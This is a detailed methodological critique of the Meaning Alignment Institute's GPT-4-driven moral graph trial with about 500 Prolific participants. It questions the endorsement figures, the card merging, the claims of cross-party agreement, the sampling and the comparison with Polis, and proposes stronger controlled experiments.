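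This case shows that the editing rule did not always work as stated, because the participant's card went forward unchanged while she still objected to it. The 97% who got as far as a card therefore include at least one person whose approval was conditional. Her survey answers are not published, but if she rated the values she "submitted and voted for" at 4 or 5, she is also among the 89.1% who felt well represented.

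This one case cannot show how often the problem occurred. The researchers picked it because her opening message was the most ideological one about abortion, and most participants presumably had less to object to. But they also thought the chat had gone well, so some of the chats they did not print could be worse. Even if they had picked it at random, finding the problem in one chat out of one would give a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true rate.

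With the chat logs, a few people could read the last exchange for each of the roughly 485 participants who reached a card and count how many answered with a plain yes, a yes after a change, a yes with a condition, or a no. This would take a few days and give better evidence of whether people endorsed their cards than another survey question would.

### Cards that participants shared

GPT-4 may have drafted this participant's card from somebody else's interview, which would explain the "loyalty and blessing" on it. Many participants saw cards written from another person's interview, because the software tried to give people with the same value the same card.

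Klingefjord and colleagues call the merging of cards that express the same value deduplication. The software kept a pool of "canonical" cards, which was empty when the trial began. After each interview, GPT-4 generated a custom card. Before showing the participant a card, the software searched the pool for cards with similar attentional policies, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A language model then judged whether any of these could be the same value. If one was, the participant saw that canonical card instead of their own, and the chatbot immediately asked how well it represented what they cared about. If none was, the custom card joined the pool. The Meaning Alignment Institute also planned to keep merging cards in the background during the trial.

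According to Klingefjord and colleagues, two cards could count as the same value only if they met all of these criteria:

- Someone instructed to follow one card's attentional policies would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone instructed to follow the other's.
- A participant who had articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- Both cards have roughly the same level of detail.
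- The people behind the two cards would see any remaining difference in the policies as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

These criteria are stricter than the one in the design post, where the Meaning Alignment Institute said that two values could be identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. But a language model applied the criteria, and two of the four required it to predict how people would react to a card. When it made these predictions, the participant had not yet seen the card, and the person it came from had usually finished their session.

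The transcript does not show whether the participant's "Religious Adherence" card was canonical or custom. If it was canonical, the match failed the criterion that a card fully capture what someone cares about, because she told the chatbot what was wrong with it. A canonical card is also awkward to edit once other people have accepted it, which might explain why the chatbot defended the wording. Klingefjord and colleagues do not say what the system did when a participant thought a canonical card fitted badly.

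Either way, the case shows how a shared card can hide a disagreement. A devout Muslim could happily accept "Religious Adherence". If the software gave him the same card, the graph would count him and the Christian participant as sharing a value, although she thinks it would be wrong to encourage him to act on it. Meaning Labs claims in *Our Tech*, a web page about the chatbot and the cards, that the cards make it possible to tell when two people have the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly want it to be easy to verify which group holds a value and where that group's boundaries lie, and the boundary was the one thing this participant kept insisting on.

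### The 95% figure

After the process, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about these merged cards, and 95% felt that their card represented them well. The researchers believed that further changes could raise this to 99%, such as using participants' approvals to adjust the embeddings so that the software would learn which cards people regard as equivalent.

This is the trial's most direct figure on how people felt about a single card, and it is a good result. But Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how many people answered, the exact question or the scale. Representing someone "well" is also a lower standard than the criteria, which require the card to capture "fully" what the person cares about. A participant could honestly say that a card represents them well while thinking that one they wrote themselves would have been better.

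The published figure also doesn't separate people by what they had seen before they answered. Some had presumably seen the canonical card in the chat and already said yes to it, so they had a reason to say yes again. Others may have accepted a custom card that the software later merged with another. Their answers would be more informative, because they could compare the new wording with wording they had already approved.

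The 95% is higher than the 89.1% from the closing survey, but the two figures come from different questions and probably from different groups of people, so the gap means little. Almost everyone was content with a card drafted from another person's interview. This may be because the software is very good at finding people who share a value, or because the cards are so general that a participant would be content with any of several.

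Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing some participants a near miss, a card that the software had considered but rejected as a different value. If 90% of those participants also felt well represented, the 95% figure would be very weak evidence about the quality of the matching, whereas a result of only 40% would be strong evidence that the matching works and that participants notice when a card is not theirs.

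### Whose words people endorsed

The trial ended with 85 canonical cards for about 485 people who had reached a card. Each canonical card began as a draft from one person's interview. If everyone submitted one card, at most 85 people ended up with a card that GPT-4 had drafted from their own answers, and about 400 ended up with one drafted from somebody else's. How many of these 400 knew the final wording when they said yes depends on how much of the merging happened during the chats rather than in the background.

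This affects how to read the word "articulated", which Klingefjord and colleagues often use for what participants did. In 60 chats, for example, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Those chats yielded 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", was "articulated" in 22% of these chats, or about 13. At most one of these participants can have given the interview from which the card was written. For the others, GPT-4 drafted a card and the software treated it as a duplicate of an existing one.

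The order in which people took part also mattered, because the pool of cards started empty. The first participants had few or no existing cards to match, so they mostly saw custom cards, and any changes they asked for could shape the wording that later participants saw. Later participants were much more likely to get a card whose wording others had already settled. A count of revisions should therefore separate early participants from late ones, and custom cards from canonical ones. A low rate of objections to custom cards would suggest that GPT-4 summarises people well, while a low rate for canonical cards would suggest only that people found the shared wording close enough.

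The Meaning Alignment Institute let the model write the cards because, according to its design post, the model's wording makes it easier for people from different ideologies to embrace the same card. That helps in building a shared model, but wording that suits many people also makes it easier for a person to accept a card that leaves out what matters most to them. Klingefjord and colleagues generated transition stories and collected votes only for canonical cards, so other participants could not judge any detail that the software dropped when it merged two cards.

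## Agreement between Republicans and Democrats

The trial's main political claim is also based on participants' votes on the canonical cards. The Meaning Alignment Institute writes that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use, despite their different views on abortion.

Agreement between Republicans and Democrats could mean that members of both parties were happy with their own cards, that the two parties ended up with the same cards, or that people with different cards agreed that some other card was wiser. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, members of both parties could be happy with their own cards even if the two parties' cards were different.

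### How each party rated its own cards

The Institute reports that participants overwhelmingly endorsed the values they submitted and voted for, and that Republicans did so "even more strongly than Democrats". Its text gives no percentages by party, but the overall figure limits how far apart the parties can have been. If 89.1% of participants agreed, half were Republicans and half Democrats, and every Republican agreed, the Democrats' rate would be 78.2% (2 × 89.1 − 100). If the sample were instead split equally between Republicans, Democrats and independents, and all the Republicans and independents agreed, the Democrats' rate would be 67.3% (3 × 89.1 − 200). So unless the groups were very unequal in size, a clear majority of each party gave a favourable answer, whatever the weaknesses of the question. A researcher should be able to work out the actual shares from the data the Institute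 released on its participants and their experience.

Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats, and they were also more likely to say that the process clarified their thinking and that they would trust it to create a wise ChatGPT. This is mildly reassuring, because the chatbot might have translated conservative convictions into liberal language, and conservatives might have resented it. Democrats reported a larger gain in respect for other participants, so Republicans weren't simply giving higher marks to everything.

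The gap may be small, though. If 92% of 200 Republicans and 87% of 200 Democrats had agreed, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 11 percentage points, which includes zero.

### Whether the parties got the same cards

The Institute writes that Republicans and Democrats "surface slightly different values" in the chat, and that the parties would have seemed to disagree if participants had simply voted for one value or another. It doesn't report which cards came mostly from one party, so it is hard to judge how small the difference was.

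Klingefjord and colleagues list two criteria beside left-wing positions on abortion and two beside right-wing positions. The first two are about the girl's own choice and autonomy, and the other two are about learning from older and more experienced people. The researchers sorted the criteria by policy and don't give the party of the people who supplied them. A single reply could follow all four, but they still reflect the old disagreement about whether she should rely on her own judgment or her elders'.

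Even a count of the cards shared by Republicans and Democrats would be hard to interpret. The software merges similar cards, which would raise the overlap. Participants' choice of question could lower it. If more Republicans picked the parenting question and more Democrats picked the one about the Capitol riot, their cards would differ for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use the drafts from before the merging, only from people who picked the same question, and check whether Republicans' drafts resemble each other more than they resemble Democrats' drafts.

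### How votes on stories became arrows

Since the parties' cards differed, the claim of convergence depends on the votes about transition stories. To write these stories, GPT-4 first grouped cards that could plausibly be wiser and less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it then described the meaningful thing both values were about, what had become clearer about the earlier value, and how that card's attentional policies should change. For "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", it wrote that both were about achievement and personal growth and that curiosity could be the more powerful driver. It turned this reasoning into the story of the exhausted narrator who discovers astronomy. Participants saw the finished story and the two cards.

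The software chose three stories for each participant to vote on, based on how close they were to the participant's own card. The 500 participants therefore cast at most 1,500 votes, or about 15 for each of the 100 arrows (edges) in the final graph. The two published accounts describe the voting and its outcome differently.

| | Meaning Alignment Institute | Klingefjord and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
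| Possible answers | Wiser, less wise, unrelated or parallel, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| Rule for keeping an arrow | No substantial minority for the opposite direction, and answers not widely scattered | A majority judges one card wiser in that context |
| Number of arrows | 71 candidates with enough votes | 100 in the final graph |
| Left out | 2 candidates, for disputed direction | Unresolved conflicts, "about 4% of the time", and the arrows of one small cycle |

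Dropping two of the 71 candidates would leave 69 arrows, not 100. The researchers may have counted more votes by the time they wrote the paper, accepted arrows with fewer votes, or relaxed the rule. It is also unclear what the 4% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of candidate arrows, about four were left out.

The difference between the two rules matters a great deal for a claim about agreement between parties. Suppose eight Democrats all vote yes on a story and seven Republicans all vote no. Under the paper's rule, this vote would create an arrow because eight out of 15 is a majority, but under the 2023 report's rule it would not, because seven out of 15 is a substantial minority. The software may well have applied the stricter rule throughout, with the paper giving only a simplified version.

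The stricter rule has a gap of its own. It measures how scattered the answers are by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of voters who gave answer $i$. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 bits when four answers are equally common. If 70% of voters think the person became wiser and the other three answers get 10% each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits. If 60% think the person became wiser and 40% think the two values are unrelated, it is only 0.97 bits. The arrow with less support therefore does better on this check. It could also pass the check on direction, since nobody thought the person had become less wise. If most of the 40% were Republicans, the graph would show agreement where the parties had actually split.

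### What dropping disputed arrows does to the consensus

A graph that leaves out disputed arrows will always appear to show agreement, so the number dropped matters. Only two of the 71 candidate arrows were dropped, which supports the Institute's case. If voters had disagreed about half of the candidates, the remaining arrows would have been very little evidence of consensus.

But the Institute reports only how many candidates it dropped because voters disagreed about direction, not how many failed because the answers were too scattered or how many pairs got too few votes to be considered. GPT-4 had also removed many possible disputes before anyone voted, because it picked pairs that looked like versions of the same concern. The 71 candidates are 2% of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 cards. A card about adhering to one's religion and a card about making one's own choice could divide the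 parties sharply, but if GPT-4 didn't classify one as a wiser form of the other, nobody would have voted on that pair.

Few arrows could also have been dropped because participants tended to say yes to any story. If each of 15 voters had a 70% chance of saying yes regardless of what the story said, about 95% of arrows would pass a majority vote, close to the rate in the paper. The 70% is hypothetical, and participants may have judged every story on its merits, but we can't tell which happened from the number of arrows that survived.

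Meaning Labs claims that a moral graph captures a community's values "including disagreements and trade offs". In the trial's graph, a missing arrow can mean that voters disagreed, that they saw the two values as separate concerns, that too few people voted, or that GPT-4 never proposed the comparison. Klingefjord and colleagues describe one case of separate concerns, in which participants saw neither igniting a child's curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment as the better option. Someone looking only at the graph could not tell this case from a disagreement.

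The omissions also create a practical problem. Where the graph lacks a recommendation, Klingefjord and colleagues would let the model choose between values, so it would have the most freedom on questions where the public had failed to agree.

The Institute calls its graph "a bridging result", meaning one that wins support from groups who usually disagree. It says that arrows appear where Republicans and Democrats agree, although it used no special formula to favour such arrows. The software measured disagreement among all voters together, which can't show whether each party agreed. If the parties are equally large, 70% support overall could mean 70% in each party, or 90% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans.

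### The query behind the cross-party claim

The Institute says that in many instances Republicans and Democrats vote for separate values and then agree that a third value is wiser than either. To confirm this, it searched its data for cases where a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and both voted for value C as wiser "than A and B respectively".

The word "respectively" means that the Republican judged C wiser than A and the Democrat judged C wiser than B. They voted on two different stories that both ended at C. For example, a Republican might approve of a story in which someone moves from obeying a pastor to thinking a decision through, and a Democrat of one in which someone moves from following her gut to thinking it through. Neither had to compare C with the other's card, and they could have quite different reasons for liking it.

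The search also asks for very little. A single Republican and a single Democrat are enough for a match, however many members of their parties voted the other way. Suppose that seven members of each party vote on each arrow and that everyone says yes 70% of the time whatever the story. The chance that at least one Republican says yes to the arrow from A to C, and at least one Democrat says yes to the arrow from B to C, is

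$$(1 - 0.3^7)^2 \approx 0.9996$$

A match is almost certain in this example, even though nobody has considered the values. On average, 4.9 of the seven Republicans and 4.9 of the seven Democrats would say yes, so this one card would produce about 24 matching pairs (4.9 × 4.9). A search for such pairs would soon find "many instances".

The calculation omits the requirement that each person must also have voted for the card the story starts from. If the 38% selection rate for cards applied here too, each voter would have a 26.6% chance of meeting both conditions (0.7 × 0.38), and the chance of a match at card C would be about 78%. On average, about eight of ten such cards would have a match. The true rate was probably higher than 38%, because the software chose stories close to each participant's own value.

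The Institute's search would often find a match even if the parties strongly disagreed. If 90% of Democrats but only 20% of Republicans called a card wiser, there would still be a 79% chance (1 − 0.8⁷) that at least one of seven Republicans did, and the search would almost certainly find a Democrat who did too.

The query shows that some Republicans and some Democrats approved of the same third card, which few people would have doubted, but it can't show that Republicans and Democrats as groups approved of it.

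A stronger test would list the share of Republicans and of Democrats who said yes to each arrow, and count the arrows with a majority in both parties. The Institute could do this with the votes it already has, though the numbers for individual arrows would be rough. If five out of seven Republicans say yes, the 95% interval for Republican support runs from about 29% to 96%. Researchers could get more from the data by pooling the arrows, for example to check whether those with strong support from Democrats also tend to have strong support from Republicans.

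Firm results on individual arrows would require a new vote. With about 80 members of each party voting on each arrow, a study would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 80% support in one party and 60% in the other. Testing a dozen important arrows this way would take 1,920 votes, or 640 people reading three stories each. That study would not be much larger than the original trial.

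### Stories written to persuade

Separate totals for each party would not rule out the possibility that Republicans and Democrats may both have agreed because the story was well told. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that their method is "susceptible to model bias" because it relies on GPT-4 to produce plausible changes in people's values. They suggest that real stories from participants' chats might one day replace the generated ones.

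The discipline story illustrates the problem. Its narrator is an exhausted adult, but the parent is asking about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The boy may already be very curious, but only about his computer. Someone could truthfully agree that the narrator became wiser and still think this boy needs more discipline.

GPT-4 could just as easily write the opposite story. A narrator who used to follow every new interest and abandon her projects might take up a daily routine that finally lets her get good at something she loves. If most participants said that this narrator had become wiser too, their votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling skill more than the merits of discipline and curiosity. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to read one story and half to read the other. They would draw an arrow between two cards only if both groups favoured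 the same card.

The Institute set itself a similar standard when discussing superintelligence, writing that the method can scale only if an AI is unable to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. That condition matters just as much in a trial with GPT-4 and 500 Americans, and the published results don't show whether the trial met it. One reader raised the broader issue in a comment on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong, asking above all whether the researchers had collected data on how the results change when the process changes in sensible ways.

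### What the parties were asked to agree about

The trial asked participants to judge how a chatbot should respond to someone, not whether abortion is wrong. The Institute chose this deliberately. It accepts that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but thinks they can agree much more on the slightly more abstract question of what the model should take into account.

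"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" gives as its example of agreement on abortion the view that when someone is confused about a choice, helping her engage with her confusion is better than helping her follow her intuition. People could agree on this way of talking to a girl considering an abortion and still want opposite things for her. A person who believes that abortion is murder could agree in the hope that she will think again and keep the pregnancy. A person who supports abortion rights could agree because the decision is hers and she should make it with a clear head.

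People also have views about what an adviser's role permits. Voters from opposing parties can agree that a librarian should help readers find books about an election without telling them whom to vote for, while still disagreeing just as much about politics. Some of the agreement in the trial may similarly be about how a chatbot should behave. That could be very useful to OpenAI, since ChatGPT has to answer people from both parties, but it is much weaker evidence that Republicans and Democrats share the same underlying values.

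The Institute's other two examples are even further from party politics. In one, participants thought ChatGPT should help people find mentors or explore their options rather than give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. They thought helping people think critically about those viewpoints was better still. These preferences are mostly about what makes a good answer on any subject.

The other is the preference for curiosity over discipline, which may be a better test of agreement than it looks. American political scientists have long measured authoritarian attitudes by asking whether curiosity or good manners is more important in a child, and the answers tend to vary with party. It would therefore be notable if a large majority of Republicans judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser, and a breakdown by party for this one arrow would be more informative than the whole cross-party query.

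### Whether the conflict was an illusion

The Institute replies to these doubts that the disagreement many people see over values is "at least partly" an illusion created by ideological commitments. Its example is the World Values Survey, which asks 60,000 people around the world whether they agree, for instance, that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The Institute suggests there might be much more agreement if the survey asked what ways of living people think faith or science protects.

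Klingefjord and colleagues think one side of a conflict is often a slogan, and the value that led someone to adopt it may not clash with anything the other side cares about. In other cases, both values are real but apply in different contexts. The researchers argue that people can often find a third value that balances two that conflict in the same context. They leave out any conflict that remains.

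They also point out that the same political position can rest on very different values. One person may favour flat organisations because she wants to hear from people without power, and another because he thinks large hierarchies are inefficient. Someone else may hold the position because of peer pressure, with no related value behind it. An ordinary opinion poll would miss these differences, which is a good reason to ask people why they believe what they do.

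Still, part of the conclusion follows from the Institute's definition of a value, which leaves out the slogans and positions that Republicans and Democrats argue about most. Finding less conflict among what is left doesn't show that the original conflict was illusory. Two people can both care deeply about protecting the vulnerable but disagree about whether that includes a foetus. That value could accurately appear on both their cards, and they would disagree about abortion as much as before.

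The researchers could have tested whether the conflict was an illusion by asking people for their views on abortion before the interview and again after they had voted. The argument would have real support if those views moved closer together, or if people came to see the other side's position as a reasonable way to honour a shared value. Neither published account reports such a question. In the one chat that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, the participant kept her religious convictions to the end.

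### Conflicts with a winner and a loser

The Meaning Alignment Institute accepts that some conflicts are real and that its method isn't suited to them. In its design post, it distinguishes between democracy as a search for solutions that suit everyone and democracy as a way of deciding who wins and who loses. It wrote that people should not use the procedure to decide winners and losers, and that it had designed several steps to filter out such questions. The interview is supposed to remove a group's collective goals. Participants then select cards as "wise", which discourages them from choosing whatever serves their own side. When they compare values, the framing assumes that a balance exists.

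The Institute thinks this filtering is acceptable if most problems have solutions that suit everyone. Abortion law is a hard case for that assumption, because a state either permits a particular abortion or forbids it, and one side loses. The trial avoided that decision by asking about a chatbot's advice. The Institute wrote in its results that people "put aside their ideological affiliations", but it can't count the resulting agreement as evidence of this, because the procedure had already asked them to do so at every step.

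The design post treats cycles in the graph as a warning sign that groups are fighting for their own interests. The Institute expected each such group to claim that its own values were more comprehensive, which would create cycles. It would then remove the arrows involved and leave the dispute to some other method. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the trial, which seems encouraging.

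Participants in the trial had little opportunity to create opposing arrows, because GPT-4 chose which cards to compare and which of them the fictional person would end up with. A Republican who disliked the result could vote no, but she couldn't propose an arrow pointing the other way. Unless GPT-4 also happened to write the opposite story, her objection could at most remove an arrow, and the resulting gap in the graph wouldn't show who had objected or why.

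## Who took part, and the comparison with Polis

All these votes and ratings came from about 500 paid participants on Prolific. Klingefjord and colleagues call the sample representative because it was matched on age, sex and political affiliation.

In a promotional case study published by Prolific (2024), Klingefjord said he had first hoped to find participants through the Institute's own network, but the task took too much of people's time. The team tried the procedure on 50 people, found that it "worked surprisingly well" and went on to the full trial.

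### What the matching covers

To match a sample to the population, researchers typically reserve a number of places for each group, such as women or Republicans, and the first suitable volunteers fill them. This gives the study about the right number of Republicans, but they are Republicans who take online studies for money and were willing to discuss a divisive question with a chatbot. They may differ from other Republicans in ways that affect their answers.

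It is unclear whether the researchers also balanced the sample by ethnicity. According to Prolific's case study, its sampling was spread across sex, age and ethnicity, whereas the Institute lists political affiliation but not ethnicity. The Institute's description is plausible, since Prolific now offers US samples of both kinds.

Slides published by the National Academies (2024) classify Prolific as an opt-in panel rather than a probability-based panel, which starts from a random sample of home addresses. Raynes and Marlar (2026), in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, a presentation for the polling company Gallup, point out that people select themselves into opt-in samples and that nobody knows how likely each person was to be included. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that "claims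 of 'representativeness' should be avoided" for such panels. Under the same guidance, it is misleading to report a margin of sampling error for them. By that standard, the interval of roughly 86% to 92% around the 89.1% would apply only to an ideal random sample, which the Institute didn't have.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares a Prolific sample with a nationally representative US sample from the polling company Ipsos, using a 2024 survey on attitudes to AI. It finds substantial differences and concludes that Prolific "cannot readily substitute" for nationally representative data in this context. According to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, but it was more educated and had lower incomes. It was also more liberal than the Ipsos sample, and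 36% were non-religious, compared with 22% for Ipsos.

The MGE sample may have leaned less liberal, since the Institute matched on party. But it did not match on religion, which is a concern because one of the three questions comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If the trial had the same 14-point surplus of non-religious people, and religious participants were 10 points less likely to feel well represented, correcting the balance would lower the overall endorsement rate by only 1.4 points (0.14 × 10). Even a 30-point gap would lower it by 4.2 points.

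The moral graph is more sensitive to the same imbalance. Each arrow has about 15 votes, so a 14-point surplus of non-religious voters replaces about two religious voters per arrow with non-religious ones. That could easily decide a close vote on whether a card about faith is wiser than a card about personal choice.

How easily participants write could affect the endorsement rate more directly, because GPT-4 can only base a card on what they type. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers than those from MTurk, Qualtrics or an undergraduate pool. Prolific advertises that its participants are known for thorough written answers, and it screens newcomers for attention, comprehension and honesty.

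Attentive participants help the study because they are less likely to approve a card they haven't read. But they also make the trial a favourable test of the interviewer. Someone who answers each question in four words would give GPT-4 much less information, and might end up with a card that is mostly guesswork. Klingefjord told Prolific that the task was "heavy" and "cognitively demanding", and that the team had been unsure whether people could do it well.

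### From joining the panel to answering the survey

Participants chose to join Prolific and then chose a study that, according to Prolific, would create guidance for ChatGPT on morally challenging questions. People who distrust ChatGPT, or who don't want to discuss their morals with software, could take another study, so the sample may underrepresent them. OpenAI found that some grant teams' online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI, which supports this concern, although many people on a paid platform probably take whatever work is available.

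Participants next picked one of the three questions, and they seem to have favored subjects they knew. Of the 500 participants, 60 (12%) mentioned having had or considered an abortion. If a third of participants picked the abortion question, those 60 would make up about 36% of that group. Klingefjord told Prolific about one such participant, a Christian who had had an abortion when she was young and wrote about the sort of kindness she had needed.

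Someone with that history is a good judge of a card about abortion advice. She knows what she wanted from others at the time, and would probably notice if the card left it out. But her endorsement is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would do with a person who has no such experience. A parent with a difficult son could pick the parenting question, but someone without children who had never faced an unwanted pregnancy and didn't follow politics had no obvious question to pick. Assigning the questions at random would have shown whether the cards also suited people who had less to say.

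About 3% of participants then failed to reach a card. The rest had to vote on cards and stories before taking the survey, and anyone who found the chatbot irritating could leave before that point.

The fairness question may also have left out some participants. According to Prolific, the last screen showed participants where their answers sat in the moral graph only if the graph already contained their values. If the researchers asked about fairness at that point, people whose card wasn't yet connected to others could not have answered. The 89% who thought their card's position was fair would then be 89% of a group smaller than the 500, and most of that group would have judged an unfinished graph.

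The published data could also include some volunteers. On 20 September 2023, about a month before it reported its results, the Meaning Alignment Institute invited newsletter readers to join the experiment. Anyone who accepted was probably sympathetic to the project. The October report and the paper describe the 500 as a Prolific sample and don't mention volunteers, but neither specifies whether the released data covers only the Prolific participants. A few volunteers would not have changed the headline rate much. If 50 of the 500 were volunteers who all agreed, the rate among the other 450 would still be 87.9%.

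### How much the missing participants could matter

The number of dropouts limits how far they could lower the endorsement rate. If the 89.1% leaves out the 3% who never reached a card, counting them all as non-endorsers lowers the rate to 86.4%. If another 10% of those with a card had left before the survey, and none of them would have endorsed it, the rate would fall to 77.8%. It would fall to 50% only if about 44% of participants were missing from the survey and all of them were dissatisfied. That seems unlikely in a paid study, where people have a reason to finish.

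This calculation assumes that the 500 includes everyone who started. If the researchers kept recruiting until 500 people had finished, those who left early might not appear in any of the figures, and the 3% would understate how many people dropped out. A count of the people who opened the first question would settle this.

No similar limit exists for people who never joined, because nobody knows how many Americans would have avoided the study or how they would have judged their cards. Suppose 40% would never have taken part, and 60% of those people would have felt well represented. Even if the rest matched the lower figure of 86.4%, the national rate would be about 76%. These numbers are invented but not extreme, and they lower the result almost four times as much as the 3% who failed to reach a card.

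How the researchers asked the question could matter just as much. If people accepted half of the inaccurate cards they were shown, only about 78% of the cards would be accurate. Following up the 15 or so people without a card would therefore add little, and it would be much more useful to recruit people who don't normally take online studies and ask them only about their own card.

### Two groups that used Polis

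Klingefjord and colleagues ran two further studies for comparison, using Polis, an online tool in which participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier exercise in choosing rules for a chatbot, had used the same tool. Each of the two comparison studies had 300 participants, in samples the researchers describe as equivalent to the MGE sample.

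| | MGE | General Polis group | Abortion Polis group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Question | One of three, which the participant picked | Which rules an AI chatbot should follow | How ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl considering an abortion |
| Starting material | An empty pool of cards | 25 statements from Collective Constitutional AI | 25 chat replies from the MGE trial |
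| What participants did | Took part in an interview, selected cards and judged stories | Submitted statements and voted on them | Submitted statements and voted on them |
| Text written for each person | A values card | None | None |

MGE scored higher than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant to both methods. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, MGE participants were more likely to think the values they submitted captured what they care about, to trust the process, and to believe their contributions would find the right place in the result. With groups of these sizes and agreement near 89% for MGE, chance alone would not normally produce a gap of more than about five percentage points.

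The Polis groups make the trial considerably more informative. If participants gave high ratings to any study that asked for their opinion, the Polis groups should have given equally high ratings. Taking part can also make people more positive. OpenAI reported that two other grant teams, Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale, found that people who had joined a deliberation became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. The Polis participants had also been consulted about AI, so some of that effect should appear in their scores too.

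However, the two methods differed in almost everything a participant did. MGE participants talked with a chatbot that asked about their lives and responded to each answer, while Polis participants were not interviewed. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, an interview alone made people feel more heard, so MGE could have scored higher on representation even if its cards had been mediocre.

Participants may also have spent different amounts of time on MGE and Polis. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the time and effort required for a 15-minute MGE session could limit the method's use, but they don't report how long the Polis sessions lasted. People tend to value a result more when they have worked for it, and telling a chatbot about a difficult time in your life takes far more effort than clicking "agree" on 20 statements.

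The task also affected what participants were rating. On Polis, people can vote for or against statements without submitting one. A question about whether "the values you submitted and voted for" express what someone cares about suits MGE much better, because everyone who reached a card had submitted something and then selected other cards they liked. A Polis user who disagreed with most of the statements might give a low rating because she found little to support.

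MGE participants also judged more polished text. They chose among cards that GPT-4 had written in a consistent and friendly style, while the abortion group began with replies that people had typed into the MGE chat, presumably including some of the slogans and rules that the interview was supposed to move beyond. The researchers had good reason to reuse these replies, since this kept the subject matter of the two studies similar.

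Participants in the two Polis groups could not pick their subject. Comparing the Polis abortion group only with MGE participants who picked the abortion question would remove part of this difference. But those MGE participants would still have chosen the subject, and many had personal experience of it.

So the comparison supports the claim that people felt better represented by MGE as a whole than by voting on short statements. An organisation choosing between the two methods may need to know little more than that. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the card's accuracy from the effect of the conversation that came before it. If GPT-4 had given everyone a slightly wrong card, participants would still have spent several minutes explaining what matters to them and had six attractive cards to choose from.

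### A control that would test the card

A better control group would go through the same interview but write its own cards. The chatbot would ask everyone the same kinds of questions until it had enough for a card. Software would then randomly assign half the participants to see a card written by GPT-4 and the other half to write their own. Those writing their own would get a blank card with space for a title, a one-sentence summary and four things to attend to, along with an example on an unrelated subject. Everyone would rate how fully their card captured what they care about before seeing anyone else's.

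The groups would have had the same conversation and spent about the same time on it, so neither the conversation nor the time could any longer explain a difference in ratings. This would also be a harder test than comparing GPT-4's card with the participant's opening message, because someone writing a card after the interview has already had help thinking the matter through.

If 89% of people endorsed the cards GPT-4 wrote for them and 80% endorsed the cards they wrote themselves, a study with about 250 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The Institute could have run this experiment with the 500 people it recruited.

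The result would need careful interpretation, because people may rate their own cards higher out of pride or lower out of annoyance at having to write them. Some would probably fail to write in terms of attentional policies at all. That failure rate would also be useful to know, because the Institute's case for the interviewer rests on the belief that people need help to put their values in this form. If most people managed easily after the interview, its questions would deserve much more credit than GPT-4's drafting.

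Researchers could also show the second group GPT-4's card after they had written their own, and let them submit either card or a mixture of the two. Participants who submitted the model's card would have chosen it over their own, and those who copied a line from it would have identified exactly what they had missed. Either would be better evidence than a rating of 4 or 5 given when no alternative was available.

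### What became of the larger graph

In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed repeating the trial with 100 cases instead of three and with participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting them and running the model would cost $50,000. A few months later, Klingefjord told Prolific that the team was looking into a graph ten times the size of the first.

But the larger graph on which he and his colleagues were fine-tuning a model in 2024 seems to have been synthetic. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists it among its projects as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", funded and in progress. Klingefjord also applied for his Manifund grant to generate synthetic data, fine-tune a model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the model. "Synthetic" presumably means that a language model produced the values and the links between them, as one had already produced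 the stories in the trial.

A synthetic graph could be useful for training, but it can't confirm the endorsement rate, because there is no interviewee to say whether a card states their value accurately. The crowd workers' ratings would have shown whether people like talking to the resulting model, but people might like it even if they would never describe their own values in its terms.

The project list and the final grant report contain no endorsement rate from a second group of people, and none of the titles of the Institute's newsletter posts up to August 2025 mention another run of the trial. In the Institute's own published work, the nine-in-ten figure therefore comes from a single trial in 2023, which used one interviewing model and three questions.

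The same project list includes a proposed moral graph on housing policy in San Francisco, for which the Institute was looking for partners. Participants would have had much more at stake than those in a study about ChatGPT's advice to strangers. A tenant who accepts a card about keeping a neighbourhood's character might look at it more critically if she thought the city would use it to decide whether to allow new flats on her street.

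### Beyond the United States

Klingefjord and colleagues say they limited the trial to Americans because of cost, and that it is not yet known how well the interview works in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Some of the difficulty would be practical. OpenAI wrote in its review of the grant programme that most teams had serious trouble recruiting people with poor access to digital technology, and that tools may work less well where they handle the local language or context badly. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler found that speech recognition software struggled to transcribe major Filipino languages. MGE avoids this problem because participants type their answers, but that excludes people who can't comfortably write at length.

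The interview may also suit some cultures better than others, because it asks about personal choices and treats a rule as a sign of a deeper value. Someone who sees the right action as a duty to her family or religion may find these questions irrelevant. She might still accept the card, since it would probably mention family or faith warmly.

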